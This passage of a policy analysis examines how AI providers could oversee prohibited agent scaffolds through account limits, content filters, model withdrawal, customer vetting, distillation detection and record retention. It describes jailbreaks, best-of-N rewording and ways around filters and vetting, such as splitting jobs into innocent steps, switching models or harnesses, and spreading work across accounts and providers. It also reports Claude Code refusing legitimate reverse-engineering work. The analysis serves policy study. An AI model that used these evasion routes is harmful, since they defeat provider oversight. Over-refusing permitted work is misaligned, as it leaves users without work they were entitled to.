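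Such programs use a model far more than a person does. A person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimates that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running in early April, and that one could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing in a full day at API prices. The dollar range must describe extreme days, because even $1,000 a day for a month would be 150 times the $200 monthly fee, while analysts cited in the same article put the gap for heavy users at a little over five times.

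Anthropic changed its policy repeatedly:

- Early in 2026 it altered a setting on its servers, and OpenClaw and three similar programs suddenly stopped working with subscriptions, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026).
- In mid-February it rewrote its terms to restrict subscription logins to its own products.
- From 4 April it made subscribers pay separately if they wanted to use OpenClaw with Claude, and it planned to extend this to all outside programs.
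- In May it announced a separate monthly credit for outside programs. The change was due on 15 June, but Anthropic suspended it about two hours after confirming it.
- On 7 October it added monthly API credits to some of its larger plans.

The result is confusing. After the June reversal, outside programs still drew on customers' subscription limits, according to Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). But three weeks later, the Invidious Musings blog post *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) quoted a warning in the coding agent Pi that using it with a Claude subscription cost extra.

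None of these rules would have stopped a determined builder. Anyone could keep running OpenClaw on Claude by paying for extra usage or using an API key at full price, though some users reported that their costs rose to 10 to 50 times their previous level. An increase that large drives out hobbyists but would hardly affect a company or government that wanted to automate AI research, so the restriction fell on the builders an oversight regime would have least reason to worry about.

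Anthropic also did not have to work out what the programs were doing, because they signed in with credentials meant for its own applications. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* forbids outside developers from using those credentials on their customers' behalf, and the company reserves the right to enforce that rule without notice. A program that uses an API key does not break this rule, however powerful it is. The episode therefore shows that a provider can shut out software that signs in with the wrong credentials, which is much easier than recognising a prohibited scaffold among paying API customers.

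Anthropic gave capacity as its reason, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the company was prioritizing customers of its own products and its API. This is believable because agents use so much capacity, but Claude Code is also an agent, and the subscription still covered it. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product and then locking out open source. He had joined OpenAI in February, so he was not neutral. Anthropic may have had both motives, and its rule would have been the same with either one.

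When Anthropic announced the separate credit in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two months of Codex free, and angry Claude subscribers said they were switching. A provider that restricts scaffolds on its own can expect its rivals to try to win its customers with similar offers.

### Blocking kinds of request

A provider can also refuse requests based on their content. It can train the model to decline them, add a rule to the model's standing instructions, or check requests with a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for a certain kind of material.

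Anthropic tried the second method in late October 2026, when it added two sentences to the instructions that Claude Code gives to the model Claude Opus 5.5. They tell the model to avoid recreating a specific existing video game, even under another name, because copying games infringes their makers' rights. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Limits Claude Code From Recreating Video Games*, Anthropic sends the rule from its own servers, and users have found no setting on their own machines that turns it off. Because the model is hosted, the company could change what a tool on its customers' computers would do without asking them to install anything.

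It also caught people who thought they were doing nothing wrong. Conflict Simulations LLC, a small business that makes digital versions of board wargames for individual clients, complained that Claude Code had begun to refuse paid work it had done for months. The refusals began only after the developer asked Claude whether the rule covered the work. Anthropic's automated support system replied that the rule applied without exception, and the developer appealed. The developer had described the work as licensed, but later admitted that the games' publishers had not authorised it. Two people could read every request and still disagree about whether this was a false positive.

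The complaints about reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates, are more clear-cut. *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026) describes how Jarred Walton, a former writer for the technology site Tom's Hardware, was checking software he was developing himself when Opus 5.5 began to refuse. He switched to the older Opus 4.8 and carried on. Another user reportedly lost an account over similar work and then got it back. Tom's Hardware, which published the article, also suggested that people could avoid the rule on games by using Opus 5.5 through another harness, since the rule seemed to exist only in Claude Code.

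A prohibited scaffold would probably be harder to block than a cloned game. Its builder could split the job into innocent-looking steps, as GTG-1002 did. If a filter blocked one step, the builder could send that step to a different model and keep using the original model for the rest. A filter broad enough to stop the whole job would also block much ordinary programming.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor whose built-in scaffold sends programmers' work to models from several companies. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's maker on 14 August 2026. SpaceX already owned xAI, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's.

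Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's contract, proposing 12 November as the last day. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The violation was distillation, or training one model on another's answers, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026). The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners, and OpenAI gave the longest notice it allowed. Until the contract ended, OpenAI would not give Cursor new models, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra.

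The cut-off would have done Cursor limited harm. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, put OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5%. Programmers could have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor with their own API keys, or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. A co-founder of Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. Cursor had also built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

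On 12 November OpenAI extended the access without setting a new end date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement to keep its models in the editor, by then renamed Grok Build. The tool now offers the entire GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). OpenAI mentioned technical progress and stronger protections on how SpaceX may use its models and their answers. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

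OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. *OpenAI fait volte-face*, an article on the French site Clubic, repeats guesses from TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before it lists its shares, and that SpaceX may hope to rent data centres to OpenAI. Nothing confirms either guess. The new protections may be real, but outsiders cannot check them, and OpenAI was selling more in December to a customer it had distrusted in August.

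OpenAI objected to Cursor's owner because of what the owner's other companies had done, and never claimed that Cursor's scaffold was dangerous. The dispute still shows how long a provider may take to drop a large customer under an ordinary commercial contract. The notice ran for 76 days, and a prohibited builder could get a lot done in that time. Anthropic closed GTG-1002's accounts far more quickly because it had caught the group breaking into other people's systems. The only part of OpenAI's decision that took effect at once was its refusal to supply new models, which would matter little under an agreement that had stopped companies from training them.

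### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Providers regularly withdraw old models for all customers. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5, o3 and several related models from its API, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Customers' fine-tuned versions stop working on the day of removal. Google redirects requests for some retired models to newer ones, and Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Scaffold builders have plenty of time to prepare for these retirements.

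The day after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic had to withdraw two models in one evening. It had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work.

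At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department, which used its export-control powers to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to its Fable and Mythos models. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The ban took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that night that it also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. Its older models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

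The letter gave no details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

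The administration feared that hostile actors could use such a method to reach the abilities that the safeguards were meant to block. This fear had a reasonable basis, since Anthropic itself had called Mythos too dangerous to release broadly, and Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards added. If only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public, a known way around them was a reason to stop and check. Some critics cited by Kahn argued much the same, saying that Anthropic had made the case against itself in its own publicity.

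Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed nothing special. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. It argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, all new releases would stop. It accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted the law to set out a process based on clear technical grounds.

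If those tests are right, the withdrawal denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere, which is a strong point in Anthropic's favour. But the published account of the tests is Anthropic's own, and they covered only the vulnerabilities in one report, so they cannot show whether someone might have extended the method. Politics also complicates the judgement. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the company's refusal to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Dean Ball, a policy expert who had served briefly in the administration, could not tell whether the order came from hostility to the company or extreme caution about national security. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the government had asked the company to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

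To get the models back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says government testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

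Anthropic does not publish the rate of these mistakes, but even a low rate matters to scaffold builders because their software makes so many calls. If a classifier wrongly stopped one call in 100, a task of 100 calls would be stopped at least once 63% of the time. The work would continue on the weaker model, perhaps with a worse result that the builder could not easily trace to the switch.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which according to Bove included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models for testing.

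It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Officials who wanted to withdraw a model because of a scaffold would need a similar scale, and would face the same argument over whether other models could do as much.

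The shutdown was as fast as any oversight regime could require, and it would have been impossible with a model whose weights were public. But anyone who had built a scaffold on Fable 5 during its first three days still had the scaffold. Opus 4.8 and rival companies' models were still running, and switching to one of them may take minutes. TecAdmin tells customers of the OpenAI models being retired that changing the model's name is enough for most code. A builder who did that on the evening of 12 June would have lost only whatever advantage Fable 5 had over the replacement.

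## Vetting customers and tracing one user across many accounts

Capping or closing an account does little if the builder can open another. Under a cap of ten attempts a day, a builder needs 46 days to be almost sure of solving a problem that the model gets right once in a hundred attempts. With 46 accounts, the same builder would finish in a day without exceeding the cap. The fifth step in the argument for hosted access is that builders cannot get the same service under other names. For that to hold, a provider has to check who its customers are when they sign up, or work out later that many accounts belong to the same person.

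### Four questions about a customer

Customer vetting can try to answer four questions, and a check that settles one of them may not help with the others.

1. Is this a real person or company?
2. Which person or company is it?
3. What is it building?
4. Who are its own customers?

A working payment card is weak evidence that a customer exists. Checking a passport against a live photograph, or finding a company in an official register, can identify the customer. Even that may not reveal who is behind a project, because fifty real people could each lend their name to it. To find out what a customer is building, the provider has to ask and then compare the answer with the customer's traffic, which is hard when a bank's software work looks much like a research group's. The provider usually has to rely on the customer to say who its own customers are.

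Much of a provider's traffic comes through other companies' products. A programmer who uses OpenAI's models inside Cursor, for example, may never have signed up with OpenAI, which sees Cursor's maker as one very large customer. Cursor's maker could attach an ID for the programmer to each request, and OpenAI could then count that person's requests without learning their name, but only if Cursor's maker assigned the IDs honestly.

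Some companies that stand between an AI developer and its users are dishonest. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an account that the company noticed because somebody had used it to write a grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Even a perfect identity check on the account holder would have identified only the reseller.

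The end user may not know which model they are using. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi models. Anthropic thinks one of those customers probably had ties to the Chinese military and was using the model to analyse surveillance footage of one person. Anthropic could not have vetted that customer at sign-up, because the customer had never chosen Claude.

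A provider can also read every word sent to its model and still not see what a product is for. A Chinese studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on its dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. According to Anthropic, the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and nobody could have seen the deception from a single exchange. The product was fraudulent because of its advertising, which Claude never received.

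### Know-your-customer rules in banking and cloud computing

Banks have dealt with versions of these questions for decades under know-your-customer rules. In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 required them to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. Since 2018 they have also had to identify the people who own 25% or more of a corporate customer, and to understand the relationship well enough to notice transactions that do not fit it.

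The banking rules also cover customers' customers. A foreign bank may hold an account with an American bank and send its own clients' payments through it, much as a reseller sends its clients' requests through one API account. American banks must examine these accounts with extra care and may not open them for shell banks, which have no physical presence anywhere.

Criminals still launder very large sums despite these rules. The checks make laundering slower and more expensive, and similar checks on AI use may achieve no more than that. Suspicious activity is also easier for banks to identify, because every payment has an amount, a sender and a recipient, and the law defines much of what counts as suspicious. Model providers have to work from text, and nobody has yet defined which scaffolds are prohibited.

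Proposals to extend such checks to computing started with cloud companies, which rent out computers. In January 2021, at the end of his first term, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department published a draft three years later. It would have required foreign resellers to do the same checks, and cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyber attacks. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked President Biden's order, on which the reporting requirement was based.

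The draft would have done little about scaffolds. It covered customers who rent machines to run software they choose, so it probably would not have applied to someone who only sends requests to a hosted model.

### Tiers of access

Model providers have introduced their own checks, with the strictest for the models that could do the most damage. Anthropic offers Fable to the general public and Mythos to approved partners. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards, so this division separates customers as much as models. Approved partners have gone through a review of who they are and what they want the model for, which would be far too slow for a million ordinary accounts.

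In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme for cybersecurity work. Individuals can verify their identity and companies can apply on behalf of a team, and OpenAI's models then refuse less of their security work. Much of that work is dual-use, meaning that an attacker would ask for the same help, so OpenAI relies partly on knowing who is asking.

Some evidence suggests that access tiers keep people out. Anthropic attributed campaigns against its generally available models to seven Chinese laboratories, but observed no attempts on Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview. This could mean that approval is hard to fake, or that the laboratories could get enough from the generally available models. One of the laboratories, Zhipu, tried to extract Fable's cyberattack abilities and gave up, but Anthropic attributes this to its safeguards, not to vetting.

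Two biology cases show more clearly what knowing a user's identity adds. Researchers had used Claude to design new toxins, mostly with a stated medical aim. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons and cannot judge an expert's intentions. Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026 because the researchers were evading its ban on use from certain countries, not because of the toxin work. It concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

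In those cases a rule about location worked where a rule about content could not, but it would also have shut out a harmless biologist in the same country. The equivalent for scaffolds might be a tier based on volume. Anyone could make a few thousand calls a day, and a customer who wanted to make millions would have to explain why. This would work only if the provider could stop people from combining many small accounts, which is the problem vetting was supposed to solve.

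Anthropic checks ordinary customers' identities mainly when their activity looks suspicious. If its systems detect signs of unauthorised resale, or of use from unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran, they can require proof of identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that don't provide it.

### Whom vetting shuts out

Vetting only suspicious accounts spares most customers an identity check. In the earlier example of a provider with a million accounts, the detector flagged about 10,000 innocent customers. Suppose that 2% of innocent customers cannot or will not show an identity document. The provider would lose about 20,000 of them if it checked everyone, but about 200 if it checked only the flagged accounts. The narrower check misses any builder the detector missed, and a builder with a valid passport would pass either check.

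Identity checks would exclude some groups more than others. Some people have no current documents, and others, such as dissidents or a journalist's sources, have good reason not to attach their names to their questions. Programmes for approved partners favour organisations that the provider already knows. Land, who worked alone, would have found it harder to get into such a programme than a bank would, though overseers worried about scaffolds might have wanted to talk to him.

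Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters exploited those routes most often. Students and small teams tend to get access on favourable terms through the same routes.

The crudest way to vet customers is by location. For national security reasons, Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The American order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 excluded every foreign national. An agreement led by the United States and China could hardly vet customers this way, because Chinese companies would presumably expect to use the permitted models too. It would have to rely more on finding out what customers were building, which providers are much worse at.

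### The 24,000 accounts

The best-documented attempt to get around customer checks involves distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed each campaign to a laboratory "with high confidence". Much of the evidence was request metadata, the information that accompanies a request apart from its text.

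| Laboratory | Exchanges | What tied the accounts together or to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing; metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

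Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The laboratories reached Claude through commercial services that resell access to it and other leading models. These services spread traffic across many accounts on Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds, and replace each account that a provider closes. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

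Anthropic responded with classifiers to detect distillation and tools to detect coordinated activity across accounts. It shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and began working to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. The company had announced no lawsuit by the next day (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). TechInformed explained that an AI company probably has no copyright in its models' answers, so it would have to rely on its terms of service.

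None of the three laboratories had responded when TechInformed published its article. Moonshot denied in July that distillation had produced its Kimi K3 model. Erik Cambria, an AI professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation is often blurry, since American laboratories use distillation too. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, suggested Anthropic might have gone public with its accusations to strengthen the case against selling advanced chips to China. Lichtenberg found that many people online had little sympathy for Anthropic, because it had itself paid authors $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded their books illegally.

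These doubts mostly concern how bad the conduct was and why Anthropic publicised it. The facts about the accounts are harder to assess, because Anthropic has not published its logs. On 8 September, American agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese AI companies of similar conduct, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). This gives Anthropic's claims some support, though the American government has its own interest in the matter. Anthropic may also have attributed some exchanges to the wrong customer, because the resellers mixed different customers' traffic.

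### What 670 exchanges per account means for limits

Dividing 16 million exchanges by 24,000 accounts gives about 670 per account. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but if they had taken only a month, the average would have been about 22 exchanges a day. Some people exceed that in a chat window, and coding agents send far more. A limit low enough to affect the average account in the network would have made Claude useless to many honest customers.

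Usage per account varied considerably around the average. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, an average of at least 3,400 per account. A limit per account might have slowed Moonshot, but the company could have used more accounts, as it apparently did later.

Five later cases include enough detail to work out a daily figure. Four come from Anthropic's September report. The fifth comes from OpenAI, which announced at the end of that month, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, that it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' private reasoning. The figures for that campaign appear in The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

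| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Requests | Period | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 days | About 2 |

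The daily figures are rough. The Zhipu figure assumes that the accounts and requests come from the same ten days, and the OpenAI figure counts only requests that fitted the extraction pattern. Even so, the two differ by a factor of about 400. Anthropic would have had to limit each customer's account to three requests a day to halve Moonshot's forwarded traffic.

A scaffold builder would need far fewer accounts than these laboratories. Four accounts, at 670 requests each, could have handled all the successful requests to GPT-5.2 in Land's full run. A builder who sent 200,000 requests a day would need only about 300 accounts, each sending 670 a day. To restrict such a builder, a provider would have to find out which accounts belong to the same person and apply its limits to that person.

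Distillers can get some training material without accounts of their own. SenseTime, another of the seven laboratories, bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. This would not work for a scaffold, which needs fresh answers to its own requests, so its builder has to keep sending requests through somebody's account.

### What makes extra accounts expensive

A provider can make each extra account more expensive to open, and it can close accounts sooner. These measures reinforce each other. Suppose, using invented prices, that a builder needs 300 accounts at a time, and that a fraudulent account costs $5 if the provider requires only an email address but $200 if it requires a verified identity.

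| | Each account lasts a month | Each account lasts two hours |
|---|---|---|
| $5 per account | $1,500 a month | $18,000 a day |
| $200 per account | $60,000 a month | $720,000 a day |

Most hobbyists would give up at $1,500 a month. A large company could easily pay $60,000 a month, so verified identity alone would not stop the builders a regime would worry about most. At $720,000 a day, access would cost more than $260 million a year on top of the model fees, and even a government might look for another route.

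Identity checks are much less useful when criminals steal access from customers who have already passed them. Anthropic found that members of the extortion group ShinyHunters had stolen companies' API keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. During that time, the account was registered to a real, identified customer.

To close accounts quickly, the provider has to recognise them as a group. Anthropic looks for similar wording, shared payment methods and similar request timing, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. It tries to trace a whole group to one organisation before acting, because closing accounts one at a time achieves little. Even closing a large group may not be enough. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of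 the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a group that shares infrastructure may contain several users.

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the data that distillers collected by 90 to 99%. The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, although the resellers controlled hundreds of thousands. Anthropic also turned away significant revenue from distillers and trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) of paid traffic.

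We can probably learn little about scaffolds from these results. Much of the improvement came from classifiers that recognise attempts to make Claude reveal its private reasoning, which is an unusual request. Anthropic says these filters wrongly stop fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. A prohibited scaffold need not make any request that distinctive, so the provider would have to find the group from payment, timing and wording alone. The reduction was also measured by Anthropic, which admitted that it had not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences.

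Similar wording in requests is weak evidence that accounts belong to one user, because many people use the same software. Requests from different copies of OpenClaw would contain many of the same standing instructions, so a program that grouped accounts by wording could mistake thousands of strangers for one operator. The same could happen with Land's solver, because anyone can now run his published code. Network addresses can also be unreliable, since everyone in a university or an office may share one. Comparing accounts also requires stored records, which are not kept for customers with zero data retention.

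Providers can also make new accounts less useful than old ones. With its latest models, Anthropic no longer lets API accounts opened since 31 August change certain earlier parts of a conversation, because distillers had exploited this. A regime could extend the idea by giving every new customer a low usage limit that rises over several months. A builder would then have to open hundreds of accounts long before needing them, and would lose months of preparation each time the provider closed a group of them. Honest new customers would also have to wait, and a start-up might well choose a provider without the rule.

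### Work divided between providers

The discussion so far assumes that all the accounts are with one provider. A builder who divides the work among several providers can use one account with each, under a real name, without breaking any rule about multiple accounts.

Some of Anthropic's cases already involve work split across several companies' models. While preparing a new model, Zhipu used another American company's best model to solve hacking exercises and Claude mainly to grade the answers, so each company saw only half of the system. The dating-app studio used Claude for the conversations, a small model from another company for reply suggestions and photo checks, and an image model for the profile pictures. Anthropic worked this out and told the other providers.

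Builders also move when one provider becomes stricter. Zhipu switched from Fable to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because its staff judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic's new defences had pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot towards OpenAI. That report relies on unnamed sources, and nobody has published technical evidence for it. If it is right, some of the 90 to 99% reduction Anthropic measured on its own platform was traffic that moved to OpenAI.

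Providers have begun to address this by sharing what they know. Other companies helped Anthropic attribute the campaigns it disclosed in February. OpenAI passed its findings on the July campaign to government channels and to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI had also found related activity in a cluster of more than 15,000 users, but could not tell whether they all belonged to one actor.

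Sharing of this kind works best against fraud. If a reseller uses the same network addresses or stolen cards everywhere, one company's discovery can help the others find its other accounts. A builder with one honest account at each of three companies leaves no such evidence. To detect that builder, the companies would have to compare ordinary customers' usage, which they have commercial reasons to keep from one another and their customers would not want shared. American banks get legal protection for sharing information about suspected money laundering, and a regime could offer AI companies something similar, but that would cover only customers whom somebody already suspected.

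A regime could instead give each verified customer a code that is the same at every provider. The providers would report only codes and totals to a central body. If the threshold for a closer look were 1,000 calls a day, a customer who made 400 calls a day at each of three providers would stay below it at each one, but the combined total of 1,200 would exceed it. The central body would not need to know the customer's name until the total passed the threshold.

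The code would have to be tied to whoever controls an account. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and has no obvious connection to MiniMax. If the check stopped at the company's registration, the shell and its parent would get different codes, so the regime would need something like the rule that banks identify who owns 25% of a corporate customer. Every important provider would also have to take part, since calls to a provider outside the system would be missing from the total.

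Even a complete total measures only volume. Land's full run sent only a few thousand successful requests to all three companies combined, and a single programmer's coding agent can make that many in a day.

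## What keeping usage records costs in privacy

To learn more than how many calls a customer makes, overseers have to look at the text of the requests, and much of that text is private. A coding agent sends its owner's source code to the model. A scaffold at a law firm may send contracts and advice written for clients, and one at a hospital may send patients' notes. The people these files describe have usually never dealt with the AI company, and many would be surprised that it has their details.

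### What a stored request exposes

A scaffold has to resend the conversation with every request, so a provider that stores all requests stores the same material many times. If an agent takes 50 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens, the last request contains 100,000 tokens, but the 50 requests together contain 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000. The first file the agent opened is in all 50 requests. Agents also read things that nobody meant to send, such as a password in a settings file.

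Some of the provider's staff can usually read stored requests. For its most capable models, Anthropic limits this to a small group of approved reviewers, who can open a conversation if, for example, the company's automated systems have flagged it. Each time they do, the access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. For customers who use Claude Fable 5 through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon's staff may review flagged requests, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

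Governments can demand stored records too, sometimes in secret. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the US National Security Agency was collecting foreigners' emails and chats from American internet companies. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the state's intelligence work. Records also leak. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats.

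Zero data retention protects customers from most of this, because a provider cannot hand over or lose text it has deleted. But the protection depends on every company that handles the request. Abdullahi mentions in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many AI providers, dropped three of them after researchers found that some prompts had been exposed or had gone through undisclosed third parties.

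### The order to keep ChatGPT's records

Courts can stop a provider from deleting text. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and it and other publishers wanted evidence that people were getting their articles through ChatGPT. They argued that users who did this might be especially likely to delete their chats. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output records it would otherwise delete, including chats deleted by users, which it normally erased within 30 days.

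OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because the company had never had their data, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. One ChatGPT user tried to intervene in the case and compared the order to mass surveillance, but Judge Wang denied his request. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

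The two sides later agreed to end the preservation order, and Judge Wang approved the agreement on 9 October 2025. OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats had stopped on 26 September. It still had to keep about four and a half months of chats that it would normally have deleted available to the publishers, and to keep preserving records from accounts that the publishers singled out. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. Judge Stein upheld that order too, in January 2026.

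The publishers in this dispute sought evidence about newspaper articles in the chats of millions of strangers, though nobody involved was trying to oversee the use of AI. A large store of business records kept to support an international agreement would attract similar requests from competitors, prosecutors and divorce lawyers unless the law that created it barred them.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

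Until June 2026, Anthropic offered zero data retention to approved business customers for all its models. When it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, it began requiring that all requests to these models and all answers be stored for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention contracts. Those customers could turn storage on for just the part of their account that used the new models, or stay with older models, for which nothing changed. Most ordinary subscribers had no reason to notice, because Anthropic already stored their chats. Flagged text can be kept much longer, up to two years under the company's general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

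Anthropic justified the rule with misuse that is visible only across many requests, such as best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight rewordings of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each wording has an independent 0.5% chance of success, 500 wordings have a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰). A filter that keeps no record of past requests cannot detect that it has already refused the same account 300 times.

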